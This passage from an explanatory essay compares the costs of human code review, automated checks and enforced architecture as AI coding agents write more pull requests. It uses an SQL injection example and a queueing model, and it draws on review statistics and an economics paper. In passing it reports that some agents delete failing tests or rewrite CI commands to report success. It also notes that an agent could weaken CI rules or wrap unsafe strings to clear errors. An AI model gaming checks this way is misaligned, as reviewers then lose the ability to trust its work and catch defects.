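# Human review, automated checks and enforced architecture: what each costs as coding agents write more code

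## How code changes are checked before they are accepted

Most commercial software is kept in a codebase that many developers edit at once. To stop people from breaking each other's work, teams rarely let anyone edit the main copy directly. A developer edits a separate copy and submits the edits together for approval, as a bundle called a change, or a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub. Other people and programs check the change, and if they find nothing wrong, someone merges it into the main codebase.

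Coding agents now produce a large share of these changes. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes and tests code over many steps, with or without a developer watching. In March 2026 agents wrote the first draft of 17% of the pull requests on GitHub. By September the share had passed 40%, or 110 million pull requests, about six times the March count. These figures come from GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). They imply that the total number of pull requests, including those written by people, more than doubled in six months, but they don't measure the quality of the code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a count made outside GitHub, found a lower share that was also rising. In the projects it studied, it attributed 1.6% of commits (saved sets of edits, several of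 which may make up one change) to AI in December 2025 and 6.7% by March.

An organisation can control the quality of its code by having someone review each change. It can also set up the programming language, libraries and merge process so that certain errors cannot enter the codebase. Review adds work with every change, while most of the work for the second approach is done in advance.

### From request to release

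A developer at an online shop might ask a coding agent to build a page where customers can look up their past orders. The agent searches the codebase for similar pages, edits a few files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again.

Some checks run before anyone else sees a code change. A linter scans the source text for patterns that usually indicate a problem. A type checker confirms that each function receives the kind of data it expects, such as a number. Tests run parts of the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an essay on supervising agents, advises running the fast checks this early, because faults caught early take less work to fix and the agent can often repair them without help.

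The agent then opens the pull request, which triggers continuous integration (CI). In CI, a server builds the program with the change and runs a fuller set of tests. Security scanners can run at this stage too. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of research on agents in software delivery, describes how GitHub scans agent-written changes before the pull request is final. One scan looks for vulnerable code, another checks outside packages against lists of known flaws, and a third searches for passwords and keys left in the text.

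Next a reviewer reads the change. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* recommends a ten-minute routine. The reviewer looks at which files changed and by how much, then checks any edits to the tests or the CI settings. Those come before the program itself because some agents, when their change fails CI, delete the failing test or alter the command so that it reports success regardless. The reviewer then searches for new helper functions that duplicate old ones, and spends the longest stretch, about three minutes, following one important piece of logic from input to output. The last two minutes are for security and evidence, such as a test that fails on the old code. The ten-minute figure is GitHub's advice rather than a measurement of what reviewers do.

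The reviewer may also be a model. GitHub, which sells an AI reviewer and recommends running it first, says that more than one in five code reviews on its platform now involve an agent. Per-output review means examining each change before it is accepted, whether a person or a model does it. For comparing costs, model review belongs with the automated checks because it uses computing time instead of a reviewer's hours.

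Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the change. The fast checks run again, and slower ones can follow. One of these is mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to see whether any test fails. Then the team deploys the new version, sometimes to a few users at first, and watches for errors. A fault that passes every check and reaches users is called an escaped defect. Bhati treats this path as a chain of gates and counts a change as output only after it has passed the gates that apply to it.

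### One bug and three ways to stop it

Suppose the agent wrote the order page like this, in Python:

```python
query = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = {customer_id}"
db.execute(query)
```

The value of `customer_id` comes from a form on the website. The program pastes whatever the visitor typed into a command in SQL, the language of databases, and runs it. A visitor who types `7` gets the orders of customer 7, but one who types `7 OR 1 = 1` gets everybody's orders, because `1 = 1` is true for every row. Programmers call this SQL injection, and on some systems it can also delete the table. A parameterised query prevents it. The programmer writes a question mark where the value belongs and passes the value separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command.

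The fix is simple, but the bug persists. In *PEP 675*, a proposal for changing Python, Srinivasan and Bleaney discuss a nearly identical example. Library documentation warns against building queries this way, but they think most users either never see such warnings or ignore them.

A reviewer can easily see the bug when the untrusted input and the unsafe query are on adjacent lines, but real code often separates them. *Safe Coding*, a technical report from Google (Kern, 2025), describes a function that takes a search condition as text and joins it into a query. Code all over the application calls that function. Each call looks harmless to a reviewer, but whether it is harmless depends on where the text came from, which may be a module that the change does not touch. Kern considers it unrealistic to expect developers to reason correctly about the whole program every time.

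Bandit, a popular security linter for Python, warns when a database query is not a fixed piece of text. Many safe queries also trigger this warning, such as one that adds a fixed phrase to limit the number of results when the user asks for a short list, and someone has to spend time dismissing these false alarms. Srinivasan and Bleaney found that in a sample of open-source projects, about a third of the calls to one database library passed the query in as a variable, which might or might not be safe. More powerful scanners such as CodeQL can distinguish more of the safe queries from the unsafe ones by tracing data from the web form to the database. However, they take minutes where a type checker takes seconds, and someone first has to define which inputs are untrusted and which operations are dangerous.

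The remaining option is a query library that does not accept unsafe queries. PEP 675 gave Python a type called `LiteralString`, for text written out in the source code. The type checker tracks this text through the program. Two such pieces joined together are still a `LiteralString`, but adding an ordinary string makes the result an ordinary string. If the library's `execute` function takes only a `LiteralString`, the type checker rejects the shop's query but accepts the parameterised one and the harmless one with the optional limit. Nobody has to trace where `customer_id` came from, because the type checker rejects any query text built from form input.

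Google uses the same idea in its own query libraries. Kern reports that this and related design patterns nearly eliminated SQL injection there. This is a company's account of its own method, but it draws on a decade of use. In a submission to NIST, the US standards agency, Google said that a few labelled blocks of code are exempt from the safety rules and that the workflow still requires a specialist to review each one.

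### Where a check becomes a constraint

An automated check inspects each finished change and gives evidence, but no guarantee, that it is sound. A structural constraint excludes a whole class of error from every change. The same tool can serve as either, depending on how a team uses it. Srinivasan and Bleaney acknowledge that programmers can suppress type errors, ignore them, or never see them because they do not run a type checker. For a team like that, the `LiteralString` type is only advisory. A linter is a typical check, but it acts more like a constraint when the merge process rejects every change that fails it.

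Here, a control counts as a constraint only if it is deterministic, mandatory and complete for its class of error. It is deterministic if the same code always gets the same verdict, mandatory if whoever writes the change cannot skip it or switch it off, and complete if it covers every instance of the error, including those nobody thought to look for. A control that lacks any of these properties counts as an automated check.

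| Control | Deterministic | Mandatory | Whole class | Counts as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test suite that must pass before merging | Usually | Yes | No, only the cases someone wrote | Automated check |
| AI reviewer that can block a merge | No | Yes | No | Automated check |
| Type checker whose errors developers may ignore | Yes | No | Yes | Automated check |
| The same type checker, required for merging, with no way to suppress errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Structural constraint |
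| Linter that blocks every forbidden link between two modules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Structural constraint |

Kern repeats Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can reveal bugs but can't prove there are none. Many teams still treat a passing test suite as proof. Tests run the program on only some inputs, and an attacker can choose any of the others.

If an agent can edit the file that defines the CI checks, it can weaken a rule in the same change that the rule was supposed to stop. A linter that blocks failing changes therefore counts as mandatory only if permissions prevent the agent from editing its settings, or if a person must approve any edit to them.

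Completeness can also fail without warning. Instead of using `LiteralString`, a library could define a type called `SafeSQL` and require every query to have that type. The type checker would enforce this without exception, but a programmer in a hurry, or an agent trying to clear an error message, could wrap an unsafe string in `SafeSQL` and the code would still pass. Srinivasan and Bleaney point out that Django, a widely used web framework, marks safe text in this way, and that at least one published vulnerability shows how the technique can fail.

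A crude rule can meet the definition of a constraint. A linter that blocked any query not written out in full where the program runs it would be deterministic and mandatory, and it would prevent injection through that function. But it would also block many of the sound queries among the third that are passed as variables. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show that a control is worth using, which depends on its drawbacks.

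### Fixed costs, marginal costs and the notation

An organisation incurs a fixed cost once, however many changes it checks, and a marginal cost with each additional change. Human review is almost entirely a marginal cost, because somebody has to read each new change, and having read the previous thousand helps only a little.

The query library, by contrast, requires most of its work up front. Someone has to design it and then convert the old code, which can be the larger job. The Python Steering Council's *Accepting PEP 675*, which announced the new type, predicted that it would be hard to tighten widely used functions that accept any string, because so much existing code relies on that freedom. After the conversion, each new change takes a few seconds of type checking, and the rule occasionally blocks a sound change. A shared library also reduces repair work. Google notes that when experts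 fix a problem in a shared framework, they remove it from every application built on that framework.

Scanners and tests fall somewhere between human review and enforced architecture. They take work to set up, then use machine time and raise false alarms as changes are checked. Rules also need upkeep as the code around them changes. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* describes building such controls as an ongoing practice rather than a one-time configuration.

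Five symbols are enough to compare these costs:

- *N* is the number of changes per month.
- *p* is the probability that a change contains a defect.
- *L* is the loss from one escaped defect.
- *r* is the cost of reviewing one change.
- *d* is the share of defects that review catches.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, and 5% of them have a defect. Review costs $50 per change and catches 60% of defects, and each defect that escapes costs $2,000. The company spends $50,000 a month on review and loses $40,000 to the 20 defects that review misses. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that merged pull requests on GitHub quadrupled within a year. If the company's changes also quadrupled and the other numbers stayed the same, review would cost $200,000 a month and escaped defects would cost $160,000. Both costs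 grow in proportion to the number of changes. The cost of designing a query library would stay the same, although its running costs would grow a little.

The arithmetic overstates the library's benefit because it uses a single *p* for every kind of defect, while a constraint prevents only the kind it targets. If 2 of the company's 50 defects were injection bugs, a perfect query library would prevent those 2 and leave 48. Review catches fewer of the defects that a constraint covers, but it can in principle catch any kind. A comparison therefore has to establish which costs grow in proportion to *N*, which grow more slowly, and which kinds of defect each control can address at all.

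Automated checks are unreliable for some kinds of error. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* reports that deterministic tools reliably catch structural faults such as duplicated code and missing test coverage, and that models can catch some of the faults that require judgement. Neither reliably catches a misdiagnosed problem or a misunderstood instruction. For example, the shop's order page could use a correctly parameterised query but never check that the visitor is the customer whose number is in the form. Anyone could then type `8` and read customer 8's orders. The type checker would accept that code, and so would any test suite that didn't test a request for another customer's orders.

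## What human review costs, and how the cost grows with volume

The review cost *r*, $50 per review in the illustration above, has five parts: regaining context, reading, rework, the second look and waiting. Before reading a change, the reviewer recalls how that part of the program works and finds out what the change is for. If something is wrong, the author reworks the change and the reviewer looks at it again, often after a day of other work, so the reviewer has to recall some of the context twice. Meanwhile the change waits, along with any work that depends on it. Unlike the other four parts, waiting takes up nobody's hours, but it postpones the benefit of the change, and a change that waits too long may conflict with newer code and need more rework.

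### Reviewing hours before coding agents

Most measurements of reviewing time predate coding agents. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites Google's 2018 case study of its own code review, in which the median developer reviewed four changes a week and the median change was accepted less than four hours after submission. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) gives Google's reviewing time as 3.2 hours a week, compared with 6.4 hours in open-source projects and 5.2 to 10 hours at another company. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) points out that managers often treat these hours as a cost of doing business and leave them out of their plans.

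Dividing Google's 3.2 hours by four reviews gives a crude estimate of 48 minutes per change, since the two figures may be different kinds of average. This excludes the author's time. Bhati cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active work by the author between sending a change for review and submitting it. Together, these make nearly two hours of paid time per change, more than half of it the author's. At a hypothetical wage of $75 an hour, *r* would be about $135, excluding any cost of waiting.

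Estimates of the wait vary. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) cites research that estimated reviews took around 24 hours at Google, at Microsoft and in open source, much longer than the four-hour median. It also cites a Microsoft study in which developers' main complaint about review was slow responses.

### How agent-written changes differ

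The largest recent dataset is from LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026), which covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. LinearB sells tools that automate review, so it benefits if customers believe that review is a bottleneck. The report separates changes that people wrote alone, changes they wrote with AI help, and changes that an agent wrote and opened itself. The 75th percentile in the table is the value that a quarter of changes exceed.

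| LinearB's figures | Without AI | With AI help | Opened by an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines changed, median | 26 | 96 | 89 |
| Lines changed, 75th percentile | 157 | 408 | 293 |
| Wait before review starts, 75th percentile | 3.4 hours | 8.3 hours | 17.6 hours |
| Time in review, 75th percentile | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 6.4 hours |

Teams merged 84.4% of the manual changes within 30 days but only 32.7% of the agents' changes. LinearB suggests that many agent changes have no human owner pushing to merge them, and that teams often give agents low-priority work. Either would lower the merge rate even if the code were good.

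Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), also from a vendor, uses data from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, the average code change was 51% larger, the median wait for a first review was 157% longer, and the median time in review was 442% longer. Agents opened fewer than 1% of these changes on their own, so the figures mostly describe people who write code with AI. The comparison also can't separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that happened at the companies over two years.

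By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 2,860 public GitHub repositories and found that merged agent changes got through faster than human ones. The agents' median was about 20 minutes in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while the human median rose from about five hours to eight. But these medians exclude unmerged changes. In 40% of agent changes, the person who started the agent was also the only person in the discussion, while 21.5% of human changes had only their author present. People who approve their own agent's work don't have to wait for a colleague, and LinearB's long waits probably reflect changes that did need a colleague's approval.

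The evidence on acceptance is mixed too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent and human changes in five repositories where the same maintainers judged both. The maintainers merged 41% of the agents' changes and 80% of the human ones. The gap arose at approval, because once someone other than the author had approved a change, they merged about 95% of both kinds. Agarwal and colleagues cite other work in which Claude's and Codex's changes did better than human ones, so the gap doesn't hold for every agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent it covered.

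Reviewers spend time on changes they reject, which raises the review time per merged change. If they read every proposed change once, LinearB's acceptance rates would imply about 3.1 reviews for each merged agent change and 1.2 for each merged manual one. The agent figure is probably too high, because reviewers close many agent changes without commenting on the code.

Agents also shift work from the author to the reviewer. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, who said that when a change arrives without a rationale, evidence of testing or an owner, the reviewer has to supply them. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 26% of human comments on agent changes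 were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human changes. Even when an agent makes the fix, a person still has to work out what is wrong and check the next attempt.

Some of the work of regaining context is avoidable. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, notes that agents reason about their choices, but tools usually discard the reasoning once the code is finished, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. He recommends that the agent attach a short log of what it was trying to do and which options it ruled out. Even with this log, the reviewer would still have to judge whether the task was worth doing.

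### Why delay grows faster than volume

Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, reports that engineers at Mergify, a vendor of merge software, each opened 1.3 changes per working day in 2023 and 2.7 in 2026. If each change takes a colleague 48 minutes to review, the rough Google figure, the reviewing load per engineer rose from about one hour a day to a little over two. Review hours grow in proportion to the number of changes, but delay does not.

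The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who can finish *c* changes a day on average, while *a* new ones arrive. The mean time *T* from a change's arrival to the end of its review, in days, is

*T* = 1 / (*c* − *a*)

Suppose the reviewer can finish 10 changes a day. If 8 arrive each day, the mean delay is 1/2, or half a day. At 9 arrivals a day it is one day, at 9.5 it is two, and at 9.84 it is 1/0.16, or 6.25 days. Raising arrivals by 23%, from 8 to 9.84 a day, makes the delay 12.5 times as long. The average number of open changes, which equals *a* × *T*, rises from 4 to about 62.

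Backlogs form because changes arrive unevenly, and time a reviewer doesn't use on a quiet morning can't be saved for a busy afternoon. A reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day has a fifth of the day spare to clear the backlog if 8 arrive on average. At an average of 9.84, only 1.6% of the day is spare, so the backlog from one busy afternoon is still there when the next one comes. If more than 10 arrive each day, the queue grows for as long as the excess lasts.

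The formula is exact only if changes arrive at random and independently at a steady average rate, review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few very long ones), and the reviewer takes changes in order of arrival, never speeds up, and never drops one. Real queues break all of these conditions. If every review took the same time, the delay at 9.84 arrivals would be about 3.2 days instead of 6.25. Bursts of arrivals lengthen the delay, and agents produce bursts. Danjou describes running seven sessions in parallel, each of which ends in a change to review. The 6.25 days is also a long-run average, and a team that began with an empty queue would take many months to approach it. The exact number therefore matters less than the steep rise in delay near full capacity, which occurs under any realistic assumptions.

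Few teams let the review queue grow without responding. Some make their changes smaller, which raises *c*. Others keep routine changes out of the human queue. Danjou would automatically merge an update to an outside package if it passes its checks. Pearson, in *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't*, says that the restaurant company Yum! Brands automated 35.8% of its pull requests and saved 321 developer hours a month. Pearson works for LinearB, and Yum! Brands is one of its customers. A team can also merge changes unread. Reviewers can also shorten the queue by skimming, which requires no decision or new tool but lowers the catch rate *d*.

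### Why reviewers may catch a smaller share of defects

LinearB's table hints that reviewers may skim long changes. At the 75th percentile, changes written with AI help were 2.6 times as long as unassisted ones but spent less time in review. This isn't proof, because the two percentiles need not describe the same changes and time in review includes idle time. Reviewers may also abandon long changes. *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment on reviewing Java code, used a change of only five files because more participants were expected to abandon a longer one.

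The best evidence that reviewers change over time comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which covers 11,429 real reviews of agent code over about seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent changes. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Across ten groups of reviews ordered by the reviewer's experience, comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first group to 0.79 in the last. The people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

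Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation: after many uneventful reviews, people look less carefully. They have some evidence against the rival explanation, that the agents improved and the reviewers noticed. Approval tracked a reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, and approval of human changes in the same repositories fell over the same months. In a follow-up on the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), the effect of experience remained after adjusting for the size of the change. But neither study measured how many defects the reviewers missed, so fewer comments might mean that *d* fell, or only that there were fewer problems to comment on.

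The experiments on rare defects are stronger, but they are not about code. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a study in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among trained radiologists and airport screeners, and several failed attempts to remove it. The effect also appears when people label data for AI systems. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets.

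These miss rates may not carry over to code review, which is more like following an argument than scanning an image. If something similar does happen, review will become worse value as agents improve. In the earlier illustration, the average review cost $50 and prevented a loss of *p* × *d* × *L* = 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60. Suppose agents improve until only 1% of changes have a defect, and reviewers, who now seldom see one, catch 40%. Then 6 defects escape per thousand changes instead of 20, but the average review still costs $50 and prevents a loss of only $8.

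Fluent code may also lower *d*. Clean formatting and sensible names used to be weak evidence that the author knew what they were doing, but agents produce both whether or not the logic is right. Agarwal and colleagues drew on a sample of 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about review, in which many writers said that polished code lowers their guard. The paper turns these opinions into hypotheses for others to test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They missed silent defects, which produce no error message, but still felt confident. The paper attributes this to their running generic checks when they needed evidence that would expose the particular fault.

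In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of the people surveyed gave AI-written changes a lower initial trust rating than human ones, and 10.9% gave them a higher one. The low approval rates in *Merged, Not Measured* suggest that some maintainers act on this distrust. It may not last, though. Yu and colleagues' reviewers also approved agent changes less often than human ones at first, but within six months they were approving them more often.

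These studies make it plausible that *d* falls as *N* grows, but none of them gives a catch rate for the same reviewers under light and heavy load, which a cost comparison needs. A calculation that holds *d* constant probably makes review look better than it is.

### Why hiring helps slowly

Adding reviewers would raise capacity, but reviewers are more useful when they already know the code. *ReviewRanker* (2023) cites a study based on interviews with seven Microsoft developers, which found that people who know the files write more useful comments and work more efficiently. Danjou says that on most teams only one or two senior engineers are trusted to approve changes in certain areas. A new colleague can't take over any of that work until the senior engineers have taught them the system.

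Training a new reviewer can shorten the queue, but it can lengthen it at first. In the earlier example, the team can review 10 changes a day and 9.84 arrive. A newcomer who adds half a review a day cuts the mean delay from 6.25 days to about 1.5. But if training takes 1% of the existing reviewers' time in the first months and the newcomer can't yet approve anything, capacity drops to 9.9 and the mean delay would rise towards 17 days if that continued. Newcomers also write code. One who opens 2.7 changes a day, Mergify's rate, has to review 2.7 a day just to offset the work they add.

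Agents may also slow the learning. Developers have traditionally come to know a codebase by writing parts of it and getting detailed comments from people who knew it better. Agarwal and colleagues' sources worry that both are becoming scarcer, so that overloaded teams already short of reviewers train fewer new ones. This too is a hypothesis, and such a slow process would be hard to see in data that cover a year or two.

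### What else review provides

The only benefit of *r* counted so far is defects caught. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025), Google's 2018 study also stressed that review helps developers understand the codebase and keeps it readable and consistent. When two people have read a piece of code, one of them can work on it while the other is away. Junior developers learn from the comments they get, and senior developers find out what the rest of the team is building.

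Review also establishes who is responsible for a change. According to *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), trust in review has traditionally rested on shared context and identifiable contributors. Osmani says that nobody can page a model at 3am. Respondents in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted to know who would maintain an AI-written change after it merged.

The value of these benefits depends on the team. A solo developer has nobody to share knowledge with, as Osmani points out, while a large company with a ten-year-old system may depend on shared knowledge. Teams also lose the benefits when only models review the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 58% of the reviewed agent changes had comments from automated agents alone. The share was 53% for human-written changes in the same repositories, so this has more to do with a change in how teams review than with who wrote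 the code. Some maintainers will have read a change without commenting.

The benefits probably don't grow in proportion to *N* either. A reviewer learns a good deal about payments from the first few changes to a payment module, but very little from the fiftieth similar one. A team could therefore keep much of the shared knowledge while reading only some of its changes, as long as the same people see enough of each area.

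Reviewers also learn which mistakes keep coming back. Danjou, borrowing from another engineer, argues that a reviewer's job is to make each comment unnecessary the next time. His example is `go fmt`, the standard Go formatter, which ended arguments about code style by laying out code automatically. People had to tire of those arguments before anyone wrote the tool, and a team that stops reading its code will find it harder to notice which rule it needs next.

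## How limited review capacity caps what gets shipped

If agents write more code every month and review hours grow slowly, a growing share of the code has to wait for review. Economists call this a weak-link problem. When a product needs several kinds of work that can't easily replace one another, the scarcest kind limits the output. Two economics papers from 2026 apply this idea to coding agents, one by following developers on GitHub and the other by following firms. In both, code grew much faster than finished software, but it is harder to establish how much of that gap is due to review.

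### Six layers from code to release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides software production into six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. A release is a version of the program that the developers package for users. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with new effort, such as assembling lines into working files or bundling edits to several files into a sensible commit. A developer, an agent or both can supply this effort.

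When an agent does the work at some layer, its contribution is

min(*a*, *φh*)

where *a* is the amount the agent produces, *h* is the time people spend reviewing it, and *φ* (phi) is the amount of agent output that one hour of review covers. The expression equals the smaller of the two quantities, so agent output counts only as far as review time covers it.

For example, at roughly 48 minutes per review, a figure from Google's data, *φ* is 1.25 changes an hour. A team with 16 hours of reviewing time a week can then cover 20 changes. If its agents open 15 changes, all 15 count, but if they open 40, only 20 count until someone reads the rest. The team can then get more from its agents by finding more review hours or by raising *φ*, for instance by asking for changes that are easier to read. If *φ* is infinite, agent output needs no review, which Demirer and colleagues call full automation.

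The tools in the study help at different layers. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, so it helps only with the lines. An interactive agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code running on the developer's own computer, writes and edits whole files while the developer watches, and it also makes commits and pull requests quicker to prepare. An autonomous agent takes a task and returns a pull request. In the model, none of these tools helps with the last two layers, projects and releases. Gains made closer to the release pass through fewer layers of human effort, so a modest improvement in preparing pull requests can increase releases by more than a large improvement in typing code.

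The model treats unreviewed agent output as useless, although real teams can merge code that nobody has read. It therefore fits a firm that insists on review better than one that doesn't.

### The ceiling on the gain

The share of a gain at one layer that reaches the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce human effort, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. As *σ* approaches 0, production needs the two in fixed proportions, the way a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels.

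Demirer and colleagues use a standard formula for production with a constant elasticity. The output *y* of a layer is

y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *x* is the output of the layer below, *e* is the effort at this layer, and *α* is a weight between 0 and 1. Now suppose that agents multiply *x* by a factor *A* and the effort *e* stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old one gives

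gain = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

*θ* (theta) is the share of the bracket in the first formula that came from *x* before the agents arrived. It also measures how strongly output responds to a small increase in *x*, so at *θ* = 0.5, the first 1% of extra code raises output by about 0.5%.

To find the ceiling, let *A* grow without limit. When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero and only 1 − *θ* is left in the bracket. Since 1/*ρ* equals *σ*/(*σ* − 1), the gain can never exceed

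ceiling = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Demirer and colleagues estimate that *σ* is about 0.25, which makes the exponent −1/3. As an illustration, unlimited code would raise the next layer's output by 26% if *θ* were 0.5, and by 71% if *θ* were 0.8. Most of the gain comes from the first increases in code. At *θ* = 0.5, twice as much code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by almost the full 26%.

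The ceiling does rise with human effort. If code is unlimited and a team doubles its effort at the next layer, that layer's output doubles. An extra hour of review can therefore be very valuable to a team that would gain almost nothing from more code.

The ceiling depends heavily on *σ*, as the table shows for three values of *θ*. The middle row uses the value that Demirer and colleagues fitted to their data.

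| Most that unlimited code can multiply the next layer's output by | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ = 0.5 | 1.26 | 2 | 8 |
| θ = 0.75 | 1.59 | 4 | 64 |
| θ = 0.8 | 1.71 | 5 | 125 |

At *σ* = 0.75 the ceiling is so high that few teams would ever notice it, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling. How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on whether *σ* really is as low as 0.25. That estimate comes from data on what developers did after they adopted AI tools.

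### What developers produced after adopting the tools

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its Copilot tools. Other tools leave traces in public projects. Claude Code, for example, reads a settings file with a distinctive name, so a developer who adds that file has probably started using the tool.

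This matched event study pairs each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active, and compares how each one's weekly output changed from its earlier average. The comparison developer's figures come from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 many developers who seemed not to use AI may have been using it privately. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people try out a new tool intensively at first and then settle down.

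| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

The last column counts only the work that agents did in their own pull requests, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. This column departs from the downward pattern at pull requests, as expected, because these agents open pull requests themselves. With interactive agents, a 741% increase in lines of code came with a 65% increase in pull requests and a 20% increase in releases.

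The paper's abstract gives cumulative figures instead. Commits rise by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when interactive agents are added, and by 180% when autonomous agents are added too. With all three kinds of tool, projects rise by 50% and releases by 30%. These totals add up separate estimates from different developers, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others an agent in 2025, so no single group in the data went through all three stages. The 30% for releases includes no gain from autonomous agents, because those agents couldn't publish releases themselves.

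Developers might adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, which would make the tool look better than it is. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an effect of 23%, some of which may be real. Both are far below the 109% for interactive agents. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits also jumped when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in late 2025, which is hard to explain by busy projects alone.

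The percentages are averages of each developer's own percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The 741% figure therefore doesn't mean that the world's codebases started growing eight times as fast.

The release figure is the least certain of the six. It covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. The estimate was 29% for Claude Code, but close to zero for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. The differences could come from the tools or from the people who chose them.

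### Does the drop from code to releases measure a bottleneck?

Counts of releases and projects would grow more slowly than lines of code even if review were instant. A team that releases monthly still makes one release a month if each has twice as many features, and a developer who works twice as fast on a single project has still worked on one project. A blog post about the paper, also called *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), raises a related objection, that the tidy production line is superficial because programming is not linear and a single commit often alters fifty files. Its author still finds the hierarchy useful for locating where human approval and coordination slow things down.

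Demirer and colleagues consider whether the drop is an artefact of verbose code, since agents tend to write more lines than a task needs. They argue that verbosity can't inflate the number of commits or pull requests, and that the gains keep shrinking beyond those layers. The pattern also appears with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. These points address inflated line counts, but not the possibility that each release contains more than it used to.

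They estimated *σ* from the autocomplete figures alone, because autocomplete helps at only one layer and any gain higher up must have passed through the layers between. Assuming that *θ* and *σ* are the same at every layer, they found that values of roughly 0.75 and 0.25 best reproduced the drop from 228% to 10%. Applying the gain formula five times with these rounded values, once for each layer above the first, turns 228% more lines into about 9% more releases. An unlimited number of lines would give only about 9.5% more. By this estimate, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the extra releases that faster typing could produce.

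The 20% gain in releases from interactive agents is above that limit, which is consistent with these agents also helping at higher layers. If agents could supply unlimited pull requests, only two layers would remain, and the same calculation would cap the gain in releases at about 32%. Demirer and colleagues describe the fitted values as suggestive because the production formula is highly stylised. The formula also holds human effort fixed, whereas real developers can use the time they save to do more review. If releases now contain more than before, the true *σ* is probably higher than 0.25, which would raise the ceiling.

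The study covers only public code, so it misses the internal software that many companies depend on. Demirer and colleagues checked this coverage against GitHub's private records for November 2025. Public activity identified only 24% of the people using autonomous agents, though it captured 73% of those people's agent use. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from the ratings and downloads of new apps.

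Those app data suggest a limit that review can't explain. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps still received about the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or users may not be finding them, but either way they had already passed whatever review their developers did.

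### What happened to review inside firms

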